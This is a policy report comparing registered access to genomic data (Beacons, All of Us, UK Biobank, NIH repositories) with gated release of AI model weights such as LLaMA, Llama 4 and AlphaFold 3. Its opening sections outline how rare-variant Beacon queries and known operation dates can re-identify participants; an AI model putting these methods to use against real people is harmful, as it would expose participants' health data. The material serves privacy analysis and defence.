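The simplest Beacons reveal much less than a frequency table, because they report only whether anyone in the dataset has a given variant. But Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante showed in 2015 that these answers can reveal whether a particular person is in the dataset. The network was growing at the time, and *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* (2017) counted 23 participating organisations.

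Suppose the target has five unrelated rare variants, each found in one person in 10,000. In a Beacon that covers 1,000 people, the chance that someone other than the target has any given one of these variants is about 10%. Five yeses in a row should therefore happen about once in 100,000 attempts if the target is not in the dataset, but every time if the target is, apart from errors in the data. A handful of queries could therefore be enough to reveal whether the target is in the dataset.

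Including more people helps, because a "yes" is less informative when many people could account for it. In a Beacon of 100,000 people, almost every one of these queries would return "yes" whether or not the target was included. However, a larger collection also contains more variants that only one or two people have, and an attacker could ask about those instead.

Another defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that including or excluding any one person makes very little difference. The more one person could change the answer, the more noise is needed. This is awkward for a Beacon, since a doctor who asks about a very rare variant wants to know whether even one other person has it, and noise that hides that person also hides the answer. Slobogin and colleagues report on a study, based partly on a survey of 21 genomic privacy experts, which suggested that existing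 techniques might not easily make up for the scientific value lost when data are hidden.

Later attacks are designed to reveal more than membership. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing participants' genomes from Beacons using summary statistics. Reconstruction would be a larger breach because the attacker would gain genetic data they did not already have.

Registration is more useful for a Beacon than for a downloadable table. A Beacon's operator handles every query, so it can limit how many each person makes and look for suspicious patterns. Without accounts, an attacker could get around a limit by returning as a new visitor. The Portuguese Beacon limits people who have only logged in, but gives confirmed researchers full access to registered datasets. A dishonest researcher there could run the test, and the main safeguard would be fear that someone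 might later examine the log.

### Individual records in All of Us

A simpler risk with individual records is that someone will recognise a participant from ordinary details such as age, race and location. In a 2023 study summarised by Slobogin and colleagues, Weiyi Xia and other researchers measured this risk for All of Us. They modelled an attacker who knows that the target is a participant and tries to find the matching record among 329,084 people.

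The researchers used a risk threshold of 0.09, consistent with guidelines from several US state and federal agencies. This is roughly the chance of picking the right person from 11 who look alike in the data. The 95th-percentile risk was below the threshold, so at least 95% of participants were within it. The risk for the remaining 5%, about 16,000 people, may have exceeded it.

Some racial and ethnic groups and some genders had higher risks, presumably because fewer participants had the same details. Some of the under-represented people the programme most wants to recruit may therefore be easier to identify.

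The study appears to cover the Registered Tier, because it tested alterations such as broader locations, the removal of public events and random date shifts. The Controlled Tier has the real dates and the genomes, so its risks could be quite different. Nothing in the published summary suggests that the attacker in the model had genetic data.

The research came from Vanderbilt, whose medical center runs the programme's data centre, so an independent test would be more convincing.

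Risk estimates can be too high if they assume a well-informed attacker. *Enabling realistic health data re-identification risk assessment through adversarial modeling* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared worst-case attackers, who know every identifying feature, with attackers who had more realistic knowledge and resources. The realistic risk was often much lower. A data holder who overestimates the risk may remove details that researchers need, such as separate categories for smaller racial groups, which All of Us combines in the Registered Tier.

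But some attackers will know a lot. Slobogin and colleagues describe *Biomedical Research Cohort Membership Disclosure on Social Media*, a study of 4,020 tweets in which more than 100 revealed that someone had joined a genetics research programme. Participants posted about 80% of those themselves, and the programmes' organisers posted the rest. Slobogin and colleagues also describe a study in which Imrul Chowdhury Anindya and others used voter records from two US states to model an attacker who buys data from brokers. The attacker could use the purchased data to link two datasets that share too few details to match directly.

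The harm from a leak depends on what the record contains. *Yves Moreau Statement for the Record* (2026) argues that leaked medical information that can be traced to a person can be a more concrete risk than a leaked genome. A record of a psychiatric admission needs no interpretation, while a genome may reveal little today and more in the future. The Registered Tier therefore needs strong protection even though it contains no genomes.

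### Approved researchers who published data by accident

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, approves each project in advance, vets the researchers and requires their institutions to sign a Material Transfer Agreement. These checks are stricter than GA4GH registration, but they have not prevented a series of data exposures.

Journals often ask researchers to publish the computer code behind their results, and some UK Biobank users accidentally included participants' data when they did so. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants in March 2026 that the organisation first found such data online in 2022 and had it removed immediately, but later found more. According to Arab 48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026), an Arabic account of a press investigation, one exposed dataset held hospital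 diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank sent the code-sharing site GitHub about 80 legal notices between July and December 2025.

The journalists found one volunteer's diagnoses using her month and year of birth and details of an operation. Collins replied that she had given them this information herself, and that he had no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly. She did cooperate, but a relative or colleague might know the same facts without asking her. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because someone who identified an acquaintance out of curiosity would have little reason to report it.

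The date shifts in the All of Us Registered Tier would make this kind of match harder, because an attacker who knew the date of one operation could not search for it directly. But the shifts preserve the time between events, so an attacker who knew the dates of two operations could still search for a patient with the same gap between them. Dates in the Controlled Tier are not shifted, so an attacker with access to that tier could search for a known date directly.

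These researchers uploaded the wrong files through carelessness, not curiosity or dishonesty, and a committee that had approved their scientific plans could hardly have predicted which of them would do so. Since 30 April 2026, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to check new files with an audit tool before posting code on GitHub. It also requires them to tell UK Biobank about their public code accounts.

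A better solution is to give researchers no copy they could upload. UK Biobank opened its secure platform in 2021 and made it the default in 2024, but by then about 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies after their agreements ended, according to findings UK Biobank's Oversight Committee published in June (UK Biobank, 2026).

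### Borrowed accounts and records for sale

The Oversight Committee was investigating a more serious incident. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' records on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual records. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought any.

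An early AP report, *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026), described the data as including DNA and cited a British minister as saying that three Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. UK Biobank later identified the data as tables of health and other information, and concluded that people had exported them from its secure platform in breach of the agreement. This later account is more detailed and probably more reliable, but it depends heavily on explanations from the institutions involved, which UK Biobank could not independently verify.

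In two of the three cases, the institutions said an outsider had used a registered researcher's account. One outsider was a postgraduate researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital who was not registered on the project, and the other was a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital. The origin of the third listing remained unclear because a screenshot matched one hospital's project but the dataset matched another's.

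Project review would not have prevented the first two cases, because UK Biobank had already approved the projects whose accounts the outsiders used. Stricter identity checks at registration would not have helped much either, since the account holders were genuine. Two-factor login, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone, can stop someone who has only a stolen password. It is less effective when a user willingly shares the account, because that user can pass on the code too.

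The secure platform also failed to prevent copying, though it made copying harder than the old system had. It blocked downloads of UK Biobank's original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained individual records. The people who copied the data altered the records and exported them as results.

UK Biobank had already planned an automated check for early 2027. It estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, which helps explain why the gap had stayed open. The Oversight Committee also warned about AI models trained on the records, which someone might prompt to reproduce them. A check that looked only for tables could miss data contained in a model.

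After the incident, UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* describes plans to reopen it gradually, with manual checks on downloads, mandatory two-factor login and automatic logout after 15 minutes of inactivity. More than 20,000 researchers had lost access, including students with thesis deadlines, although few people had been involved in the breach.

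All of Us should be better protected against borrowed accounts because it already requires two-step login and photo identification. But it lets researchers take out summary results, so the UK Biobank incident is a good reason to want proof that its controls can stop someone from taking out records disguised as results.

### Misuse at NIH repositories

A separate investigation found problems in NIH's genomic repositories, where committees normally review requests for controlled data. El Español's *Escándalo eugenésico en EEUU* (2026), relaying New York Times reporting, reports at least 63 incidents since 2007, or roughly three a year across 28 repositories. The incidents include improper releases to researchers, unauthorised uses and exposure to theft, so they vary widely in seriousness. The count excludes any undetected misuse.

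In the most troubling case, people wrote articles that used data from more than 20,000 children to argue that racial groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons. The children had joined two studies of brain development, and the researchers running one of them had promised families that they would keep the data safe. A researcher with access had supplied the data to the writers, who lacked permission to use it. NIH was already investigating that researcher over another study.

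A committee might well have refused an honest request to do this work, but nobody had to submit one. Once an approved user shared the data, the committee could no longer control how others used it. Suspending the researcher's access during the earlier investigation could have helped if he had not already downloaded the data. A secure workspace with checks on exports would have helped more by keeping the records under NIH's control.

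Registered access alone would not have protected participants better, since a registered user would not even have had to state a purpose. The All of Us code of conduct would forbid sharing the records, and the programme's stigma policy would cover the research, but the programme would also rely on its workspace to keep the data from other people.

El Español also describes a person in China who obtained data from one of the same child studies in 2024 by pretending to belong to a US university. The identity and role checks failed, and any registration system needs those checks too. Requiring a login through the university or calling its switchboard might have exposed the false claim. At All of Us, the university's contact could also have noticed the name on the monthly list of users.

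### How much protection comes from registration?

Registration can provide much of the protection for summary data. It gives the data holder each user's name, discourages casual misuse and makes query limits harder to avoid. This may be enough for many datasets, because a membership attack usually requires the target's genetic data and often reveals only that the target is in the dataset. Registration is less convincing for a study of a stigmatised disease or a small population, where revealing this could do real harm.

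Most of the protection for individual records has to come from measures other than registration. Altering the data reduces the harm even after someone steals a copy, and a secure workspace can stop copies from leaving if the operator checks exports properly. Registration mainly helps the data holder find the person responsible afterwards, and it may not be enough for that. In the two Chinese cases with a clear explanation, UK Biobank's analysts traced the records to approved projects by examining samples of the data for sale. They then had to rely on the lead researcher at each hospital to tell them that an outsider had used a registered account.

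The incidents also suggest that dropping project review weakens security less than it may seem. Reviewers could not stop approved researchers from lending accounts, sharing copies or uploading the wrong files. A data holder deciding whether registration is enough for individual records should therefore ask first whether users can take the records away. If they can, a committee's approval does little to protect participants once the records have been taken.

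## Who cannot register?

Registered access depends on a person's role, but most people can prove their role only through an employer. Licensed clinicians are the main exception in the GA4GH model, because they hold their licences personally. All of Us is stricter, since nobody can register until their institution signs a DURA.

Affiliation is only a rough guide to whether someone will handle data responsibly. A retired geneticist without a university account cannot register for All of Us on her own, but a teacher at Jennings Senior High School probably can, because the All of Us Research Program's *Registered Institutions* lists the school and the programme counts secondary schools as academic institutions.

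All of Us needs an organisation that will sign a contract, read the monthly list of users and face penalties if something goes wrong. It doesn't need the organisation to confirm anyone's identity, because it already checks photo identification. The retired geneticist could promise to follow the rules, but she would have no employer to discipline her if she broke them.

### Which institutions can join All of Us?

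On its registration page, the All of Us Research Program offers access to people from academic institutions, health care institutions, not-for-profit organisations and government bodies. These categories are defined broadly enough that a single dentist's office counts as a health care institution and foreign governments count as government bodies.

It is unclear whether companies can register with the All of Us Research Program, because the programme's own pages conflict. In July 2024, it announced that commercial organisations could apply (All of Us Research Program, 2024). It had opened the data to researchers in 2020 and widened eligibility gradually while it tested the platform and its privacy protections. Josh Denny, the programme's chief executive, called companies "key partners in bringing discoveries out of the lab". Company researchers often worked with universities and hospitals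 already, and direct access would let them analyse the data themselves. They would have the same contract, training requirement and download ban as everyone else.

The list of institutions with agreements includes the drug companies Eli Lilly and Roche, and Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines. The All of Us Research Program's *Access and DURA Support Questions* confirms that commercial researchers can register. But the registration page leaves companies out and says the programme plans to admit additional researchers "in the future". This wording may predate July 2024 or reflect a later change of policy. A company without an agreement should ask whether it can register before it plans a study around the data.

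Institutions outside the United States can join on the same terms, except those in a few countries that US rules now exclude. In August 2024, more than 865 organisations had agreements, and over 135 of them were international (All of Us Research Program, 2025). The international organisations include Kyoto University, the University of Edinburgh and the Aga Khan University.

### People without a signed agreement

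The All of Us Research Program describes its access framework as open to citizen scientists, community scientists and people who do research outside academic medical centres. However, an independent researcher has no institution to sign the agreement, and the programme doesn't accept generic email domains such as Gmail. Unless she joins an organisation that has signed, she can use only the summary statistics in the Public Tier.

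She could perhaps set up a small non-profit with its own email domain, because the programme's definition of a not-for-profit organisation sets no minimum size. But she might then be the researcher, the signing official and the person who receives the monthly list of users. The agreement would give the programme a legal entity to take action against, but it would add no real supervision.

An established patient group has a better chance. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, the Mast Cell Disease Society and the Solve ME/CFS Initiative, which works on chronic fatigue syndrome, all have agreements. An informal online group for people with a rare disease would struggle, even if some of its members had given their own data to All of Us, because it probably has nobody with authority to sign a contract.

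Whether a journalist can register depends on their employer and purpose. A commercial newspaper would face the same uncertainty as other companies, while a non-profit newsroom could in principle sign. However, the code of conduct allows only biomedical or health research, so a reporter who wanted to test the programme's security would struggle to describe an eligible project. Unregistered journalists can still read the public project directory and ask the Resource Access Board to examine a study. Journalists found UK Biobank's leaked records without registering because the records were already online, but an outsider would find it much harder to discover a weakness inside a secure workspace.

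A scientist at a small college may be unable to register only because the college has not signed an agreement. NIH says that All of Us gives scientists at rural universities "the same access as those at major research institutions", which is true once the university has signed. Many smaller institutions have signed, including community colleges and the tribal college Diné College. By August 2024, 44 historically Black colleges and universities and 73 Hispanic-serving institutions had agreements.

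One interested scientist must persuade the college to negotiate a contract that may have only one user. The programme advises researchers to contact their signing official regularly to show interest. If the official refuses, the programme promises to tell the researcher within two business days, but its guidance describes no other way to register.

Changing jobs can create the same problem for a registered researcher. The *All of Us Researcher Workbench Account Management Policy* lets users move their accounts to a new institution, but if that institution has no agreement, the researcher would presumably have to stop work until it signed one.

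### What happened to GA4GH's plans to admit more people?

Dyke and colleagues anticipated many of these exclusions in 2018 and proposed several ways to reduce them. ELIXIR later adopted vouching, which is easiest for students and trainees who have a supervisor. An independent researcher would need a registered colleague who knows her and is willing to take some responsibility for the claim.

Another proposal was for data access committees to assess unusual applicants individually. ELIXIR's 2021 account of its service did not list this among the ways to prove researcher status, so it does not seem to have become a normal route at ELIXIR.

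Dyke and colleagues also expected registered access eventually to include patients, citizen scientists, journalists and volunteer health-care providers, and planned to consider these groups "in the near future", after consulting research participants and patient advocates. So far, neither the standard Passport visas nor GA4GH's registry of custom visas includes one for members of the public. A data holder could still set up its own arrangement for them, but other data holders would not automatically recognise it.

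Consent is a good reason for caution here, because someone who agreed to share data with researchers may not have agreed to share them with a newspaper. A new type of visa would not change that. Consent is less of an obstacle to the plans for industry researchers, at least where participants accepted commercial use. Dyke and colleagues called for a system comparable to university logins for these researchers, but ELIXIR's 2021 account does not describe one.

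Dyke and colleagues mention a different approach used by mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. Its public portal required users to verify their identity, complete training and accept conditions online. Training is closer to a test of competence than a job title is, and people without an employer can complete it. But the data holder would still have no institution to turn to if one of them misused the data, so this approach would suit summary data or a secure workspace better than downloadable records.

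### Where university logins reach

The easiest GA4GH route depends on an academic login federation. In 2018, 72 countries had one, well under half of the world's total, and that count doesn't show how many universities in each country had joined. Some institutions that had joined hesitated to send researchers' details abroad because of data protection law.

A researcher outside these federations needs a university representative or a registered colleague to vouch for them, which is easier for people who already work with well-connected universities. Scientists who have few foreign contacts and work at a university with little technical support may have the most trouble registering.

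### How location became a condition

A researcher with a suitable role and a willing institution can still be excluded because of the country they are in. On 8 January 2025, the US Justice Department issued a rule, 28 CFR Part 202, that restricts access to Americans' sensitive personal data and biological samples by "covered persons" connected with countries that the US government considers a security concern. Covered persons include organisations based in one of these countries or at least half owned from one, and foreign individuals who mainly live there or work for such an organisation.

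The rule also affects people who obtained the data legitimately. According to the All of Us Research Program's *All of Us Data and Research Center Policy on Sensitive U.S. Data* (2025), data providers must contractually require recipients to prevent covered persons from gaining access later. A university in Boston must therefore consider its foreign collaborators as well as its own staff.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), released on 2 April, barred institutions located in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from accessing NIH controlled-access repositories, effective 4 April. The ban depends on the institution's location, not the researcher's citizenship, so it excludes a British scientist at a university in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen at a Boston hospital.

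All of Us updated its policy on 9 April 2025 to apply the Justice Department rule to every institution that has a DURA or is seeking one. The institution must ensure that only authorised users see the data, and could lose its contract or face legal action if it fails. The programme's list of registered institutions has included at least five Hong Kong universities that had signed DURAs, but the rule now appears to exclude their researchers. The programme's support page still states that international researchers can register and doesn't mention the excluded countries, so an applicant in one of them could waste months on a DURA.

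In September 2025, NIH built on the ban by setting security and operating standards for its controlled-access repositories. That month it also issued a separate policy on biological samples, which Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, describes as going beyond the Justice Department's requirements. In December, NIH proposed revising its Genomic Data Sharing Policy to reduce overlap with its recent directives. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), lists the country ban among those directives and gives no sign that NIH intended to relax it.

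The restrictions also affected people outside the listed countries. Terra's *New NIH external identity restrictions for NIH controlled access data* explains that users with free email accounts, such as Gmail, could no longer link their accounts to an NIH identity. Terra temporarily closed workspaces that might hold sensitive data, then reopened them to users with institutional or corporate accounts and the proper authorisation. A free email address gives a platform little evidence of where someone works, so a rule about foreign institutions made affiliation more important for Americans too.

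### Security and the cost to research

The official reason for the restrictions is national security. NIH (2025) says its policy on biological samples is meant to protect Americans' health-related data from "foreign adversary misuse". There is also a practical argument for restricting registered access. The GA4GH model relies on an institution to investigate its own researchers after a misuse, and a US data holder may have little power over a university in a country whose government will not cooperate. UK Biobank had this difficulty in 2026, when it could not independently verify Chinese institutions' explanations for records offered for sale.

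The main objection on research grounds is that a ban by country also excludes careful scientists and interrupts legitimate work. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports, citing an NIH spokesperson, that the agency was ending any remaining projects at the affected institutions. The affected repositories hold data on cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health and adolescent brain development, and include a cancer statistics database that scientists in China used heavily. Losing access partway through a study could waste years of work, and researchers had only two days to finish an analysis.

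The ban also conflicts with All of Us's own case for wide access. Katherine Blizinsky, the programme's director of policy, argued in 2024 that the data have more potential to benefit participants when more people can use them. She was explaining the decision to admit companies, but her reasoning also applies to a cancer researcher in Shanghai. A secure workspace with reliable checks on exports could reduce the risk of admitting that researcher.

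A ban by location depends on the same affiliation checks that registration uses. In 2024, a person in China obtained NIH data by pretending to belong to a US university. The 2025 ban would not have stopped this unless someone had checked the claim, and it gives people in the listed countries more reason to invent a US affiliation.

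## What do developers check today before they hand over model weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge, or train it further to change how it behaves. The developer cannot take the copies back, so releasing weights is more like letting researchers download patient records than answering a Beacon query.

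Some developers let anyone download their weights. Others use gated release, where people must first give their details, accept terms or get approval. Developers can also keep the weights and offer hosted access, which lets people use the model on the provider's computers.

The table compares four kinds of gated release against the checks used for genomic data. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models and datasets. Llama, originally written LLaMA, is Meta's family of language models. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules.

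| Check | Hugging Face's default gate | First LLaMA release (2023) | Llama 4 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account with a username and email address | Details in an application | Legal name, date of birth and email address, as the user states them | Name, organisational email address and Google account |
| Role | None | Meta decided case by case, mainly for researchers | User states a job title | User states an affiliation |
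| Terms | Whatever the publisher sets | Non-commercial research licence | Licence and acceptable use policy | Non-commercial terms |
| Institution | None | Had to be of an eligible kind | User names it | User names it and links to a page showing that it exists |
| Purpose | None, unless the publisher adds a question | Research | Some uses banned, but no question about the user's plans | Non-commercial, but no question about the project |
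| Passing on copies | Depends on the licence | Meta treated public copies as unauthorised | Allowed, with the licence attached | Allowed only within the organisation |

### Hugging Face's gates

A publisher on Hugging Face can require people to request access before they download a model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the publisher. By default, the site then approves them automatically. The genomic browser Bravo had a similar process but asked for a work email address.

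The publisher can switch to manual approval and add questions. Hugging Face's sample form has fields for company and country, a menu of intended uses (research, education or other) and a box to confirm that the use is non-commercial. The site's standard process does not include confirmation from an employer, so the publisher has to decide whether to believe the answers.

Publishers can also download a report on everyone who has requested access. It lists each person's username, profile name, email address and status, and when they made the request. A publisher could use it to contact users about a fault in the model, but it would be less useful for tracing someone who signed up with a false name and a disposable email address.

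Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not whole organisations. A publisher can withdraw access at any time without notice, or reset a request so that the user must accept the terms again. Neither step deletes weights the user has already downloaded.

Gates on datasets work in much the same way. In its instructions for dataset publishers, Hugging Face suggests a statement in which users agree not to try to identify people in the data. The GA4GH model includes almost the same promise, but also requires users to have a confirmed role.

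Publishers can also block users in the European Union if a model's licence forbids distribution there. The site estimates a user's location from their internet address, so a European researcher could pass the check while travelling in Canada.

A publisher that wants stricter checks can run them on its own website and use a script to tell Hugging Face whom to approve. Meta did this when it first released Llama 2. In principle, a publisher could use the same method to admit only people whose researcher status an outside registry has confirmed.

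### The first LLaMA release

Meta at first restricted access to its model weights much more than it does now. On 24 February 2023 it announced four LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion parameters (weights). In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company said it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and industry research laboratories. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence focused on research. Meta said these limits were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

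In the announcement, Meta also argued for sharing the models. Few researchers could afford to train large models, which it said held back work on problems such as bias and false information. The smaller LLaMA models needed less computing power, so more people could study them.

It is unclear how carefully Meta assessed the applications. The Decoder reported that, according to numerous Reddit comments, Meta granted access without asking many questions. These comments are weak evidence, but Meta did not publish how many people it approved or refused.

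On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking access requests, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so removing one copy does not stop the file from spreading. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

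Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but said the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The statement does not show whether an approved researcher shared the files or an outsider got them another way.

Users soon put copies of the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. According to GitHub's notice about one copy, Meta considered it unauthorised distribution and a possible copyright infringement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

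The takedowns could not stop people who already had the files from using them. *Runaway LLaMA* describes users adapting the models to widely available hardware. One person ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a chip for AI computing, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. The cost of hardware therefore gave Meta little protection once the weights were public.

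In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). In the letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they raised the possibility of spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed these risks before the release.

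Others saw the leak as a reason for more openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) describes a dispute between people who wanted outside researchers to examine AI systems and critics who feared that openness would make misuse easier. Some supporters of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build better safeguards. Meta said it would continue its open research.

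### What Meta asks now

Later Llama models are available to the general public as well as to researchers. Applicants fill in Meta's form, *Request Access to Llama Models*, with their legal name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. Meta warns that people who abbreviate their organisation's name may not get access. The form has no field for how applicants plan to use the models.

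These details could help Meta exclude applicants who are too young to accept the licence or barred by trade rules. However, a self-reported job title is much weaker evidence of an applicant's role than a statement from their employer.

Approval is not always quick. Hugging Face's *What is the minimum hardware needed to run Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct with vLLM?*, a discussion page for one of the models, lists threads that include requests from students and a complaint that permission was "still pending". The thread titles suggest that some people had to wait, but they don't show how many or why.

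The form matters less because the licence lets users pass the model on to people who haven't filled it in. The terms in Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* allow users to copy, modify and redistribute the model if they include the licence and display "Built with Llama". If a student downloads Llama 4 and gives a copy to a friend, the friend must follow the licence, because anyone who uses the model agrees to it, but she never has to give Meta her name. This kind of sharing counted as a leak in 2023, but the licence now permits it.

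The licence still requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 to get separate permission. Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, who must then delete the model. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see what people enter into a downloaded model or what it produces, unless they share this with Meta or publish it. Meta would therefore usually depend on someone else to report a breach.

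Meta's acceptable use policy also bans uses such as operating critical infrastructure. A researcher, university or government agency that wants to do something it prohibits can write to Meta, which considers these requests case by case. This is the closest Meta now comes to reviewing projects, and it happens only if the user tells Meta that the planned use would otherwise break the rules.

Location rules are stricter for Llama models that handle images as well as text. Meta does not license these to people who live in the EU or to companies based mainly there. An engineer who lives in Paris and works for a US company may still use one for work, but not for a personal project. Her employer's location matters more than hers, as it does under NIH's ban on institutions in certain countries.

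Meta has since moved further from registration. On 10 August 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that the model uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and redistribution. The licence does not require users to identify themselves or describe their work.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind checks affiliation more closely than Meta does. It released the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Anyone can get the code from GitHub, but people must apply to Google for the weights.

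Google DeepMind's application form for the AlphaFold 3 weights is for people affiliated with non-commercial organisations, such as universities, research institutes and government bodies. Journalism organisations are also eligible, whereas reporters generally struggle to qualify for registered access to genomic data.

Applicants give their name, country, organisational email address and Google account. They also name their organisation and link to its website, or to another public page that confirms it exists, such as a LinkedIn page. Requiring a public page should make it harder to invent an organisation, but a real university's website does not prove that an applicant works there.

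The email address is better evidence. Boston University tells its researchers that the download link goes to the first email address on the form, which is meant to be the organisational one. Someone who falsely claimed to work at the university would need access to a university inbox to get the link. But, as with genomic registration, a university address does not show that its holder does research.

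According to Boston University's guide, the only question on the form's second page is whether the applicant will give other researchers in the organisation access to the weights, and the last page covers the terms. Google does not ask which proteins the applicant wants to study or why. It decides at its "sole discretion", does not explain how it judges applications, and aims to reply within two to three business days. The doctoral student who needed her supervisor to vouch for her at ELIXIR could apply to Google herself.

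AlphaFold 3's terms are much tighter than Meta's. Users may not share the weights outside their organisation, use them for commercial work, or train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions. These restrictions seem designed mainly to protect Google's commercial interests, since they have little to do with whether a person might use the model to cause harm.

Google adds a unique identifier to each copy of the weights and keeps a record of the request, even if the user deletes their Google account. If a copy appeared online, the identifier could help Google find out who requested it. This would have been useful to Meta in 2023, when its LLaMA weights leaked. However, the identifier might not survive deliberate changes to the file, and it would not let Google recall leaked weights.

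Sharing within a university makes tracing a leak harder. The University of York's *AlphaFold 3* page says researchers who want to use the weights on Viking, the university's computing cluster, must read the terms and fill in a form. The university's system should then add them to the right user group within 24 hours. If several users worked from one copy, Google's identifier would lead back only to whoever had requested that copy, and York would have to work out which user had leaked it.

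Researchers can also use AlphaFold Server, a hosted version for non-commercial work, without downloading anything. Google DeepMind says in its instructions for the code that the server supports a more limited set of ligands (molecules that bind to proteins), so a biologist studying an unusual drug compound may still need the weights.

Google DeepMind's rules vary across its biological models. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* covers a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. It lets users modify and distribute the model, subject to restrictions on use, under a licence that Google can revoke.

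### Leaving out dangerous training data

Some developers of biological models limit what the model learns, whether or not they also limit who can download it. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. They then released the weights openly. EvolutionaryScale filtered viral and toxin sequences out of the training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, and offered larger versions through its own hosted service.

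Filtering sequences out of the training data offers some protection even if users lie when they register or the weights leak. But it also makes the model less useful to a scientist developing a vaccine. A skilled user could train the model further on the missing sequences, many of which are in public databases, so filtering protects more against casual misuse than against someone with expertise, time and computing power.

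### Verified users without the weights

AI companies have also begun to check users more closely before giving them access to risky capabilities. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, through which individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for their security teams. It is meant to let people who protect computer systems use the model for work it might otherwise refuse, such as testing software for weaknesses.

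In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a smaller group of technology companies and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic chose the participating organisations, so being a security researcher was not enough to get access.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar exceptions in biology, where they can relax some restrictions for organisations they have vetted. Their safety filters block some questions that could help someone make a biological weapon but that a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to ask.

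**These programmes give hosted access, not weights.** A verified user sends requests to a model running on computers the provider controls. If the user turns out to have lied, the provider can close the account, and the user has no copy of the model to keep running. The provider may also be able to review the account's activity. This makes the programmes more like the All of Us Researcher Workbench than like AlphaFold 3's download.

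### Proposals for biological AI tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has used its AIxBio Global Forum to propose managed access for biological AI tools, in which developers would match restrictions to each tool's potential for harm. A tool that predicts the shape of common proteins might stay open to everyone, while one that could help redesign a dangerous virus might be available only to people with a legitimate reason to use it.

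Managed access is broader than registered access, because a developer could check users' identities, review their projects, offer only hosted access or combine these measures. The developer could also treat two tools differently even if the same scientist wanted both, whereas GA4GH registration treats all datasets in its tier alike.

University laboratories build many biological models, and a laboratory that publishes one may have nobody to verify hundreds of applicants or answer appeals. If each laboratory ran its own checks, scientists would have to apply repeatedly, which is the problem that led GA4GH to propose registration. A shared service could reduce this work, but developers would first have to agree on whom to trust.

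### Who confirms that the user is a researcher?

Unlike GA4GH registration, none of the standard processes for downloading weights described here requires independent confirmation of a researcher's role. Hugging Face's default gate collects contact details, and Meta accepts the job title users give. AlphaFold 3 comes closest among current releases because its download link goes to an organisational email address, but this shows only that the recipient is connected to the organisation.

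Meta limited the first LLaMA release largely to researchers and reviewed applications case by case. It may have confirmed some applicants' roles, but it did not publish a rule that an employer or colleague had to confirm them. Providers of the hosted programmes can vet users more closely, especially when they select whole organisations, but approved users still do not receive the weights.

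## Would a registered tier work for model weights?

The download forms for Llama 4 and AlphaFold 3 do not require an employer or colleague to confirm that an applicant does research. Users of Apertus, a family of open models, can download the weights from Hugging Face once they agree to an acceptable use policy, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). A registered tier would also require someone to confirm the user's role, but would still let researchers choose their own projects.

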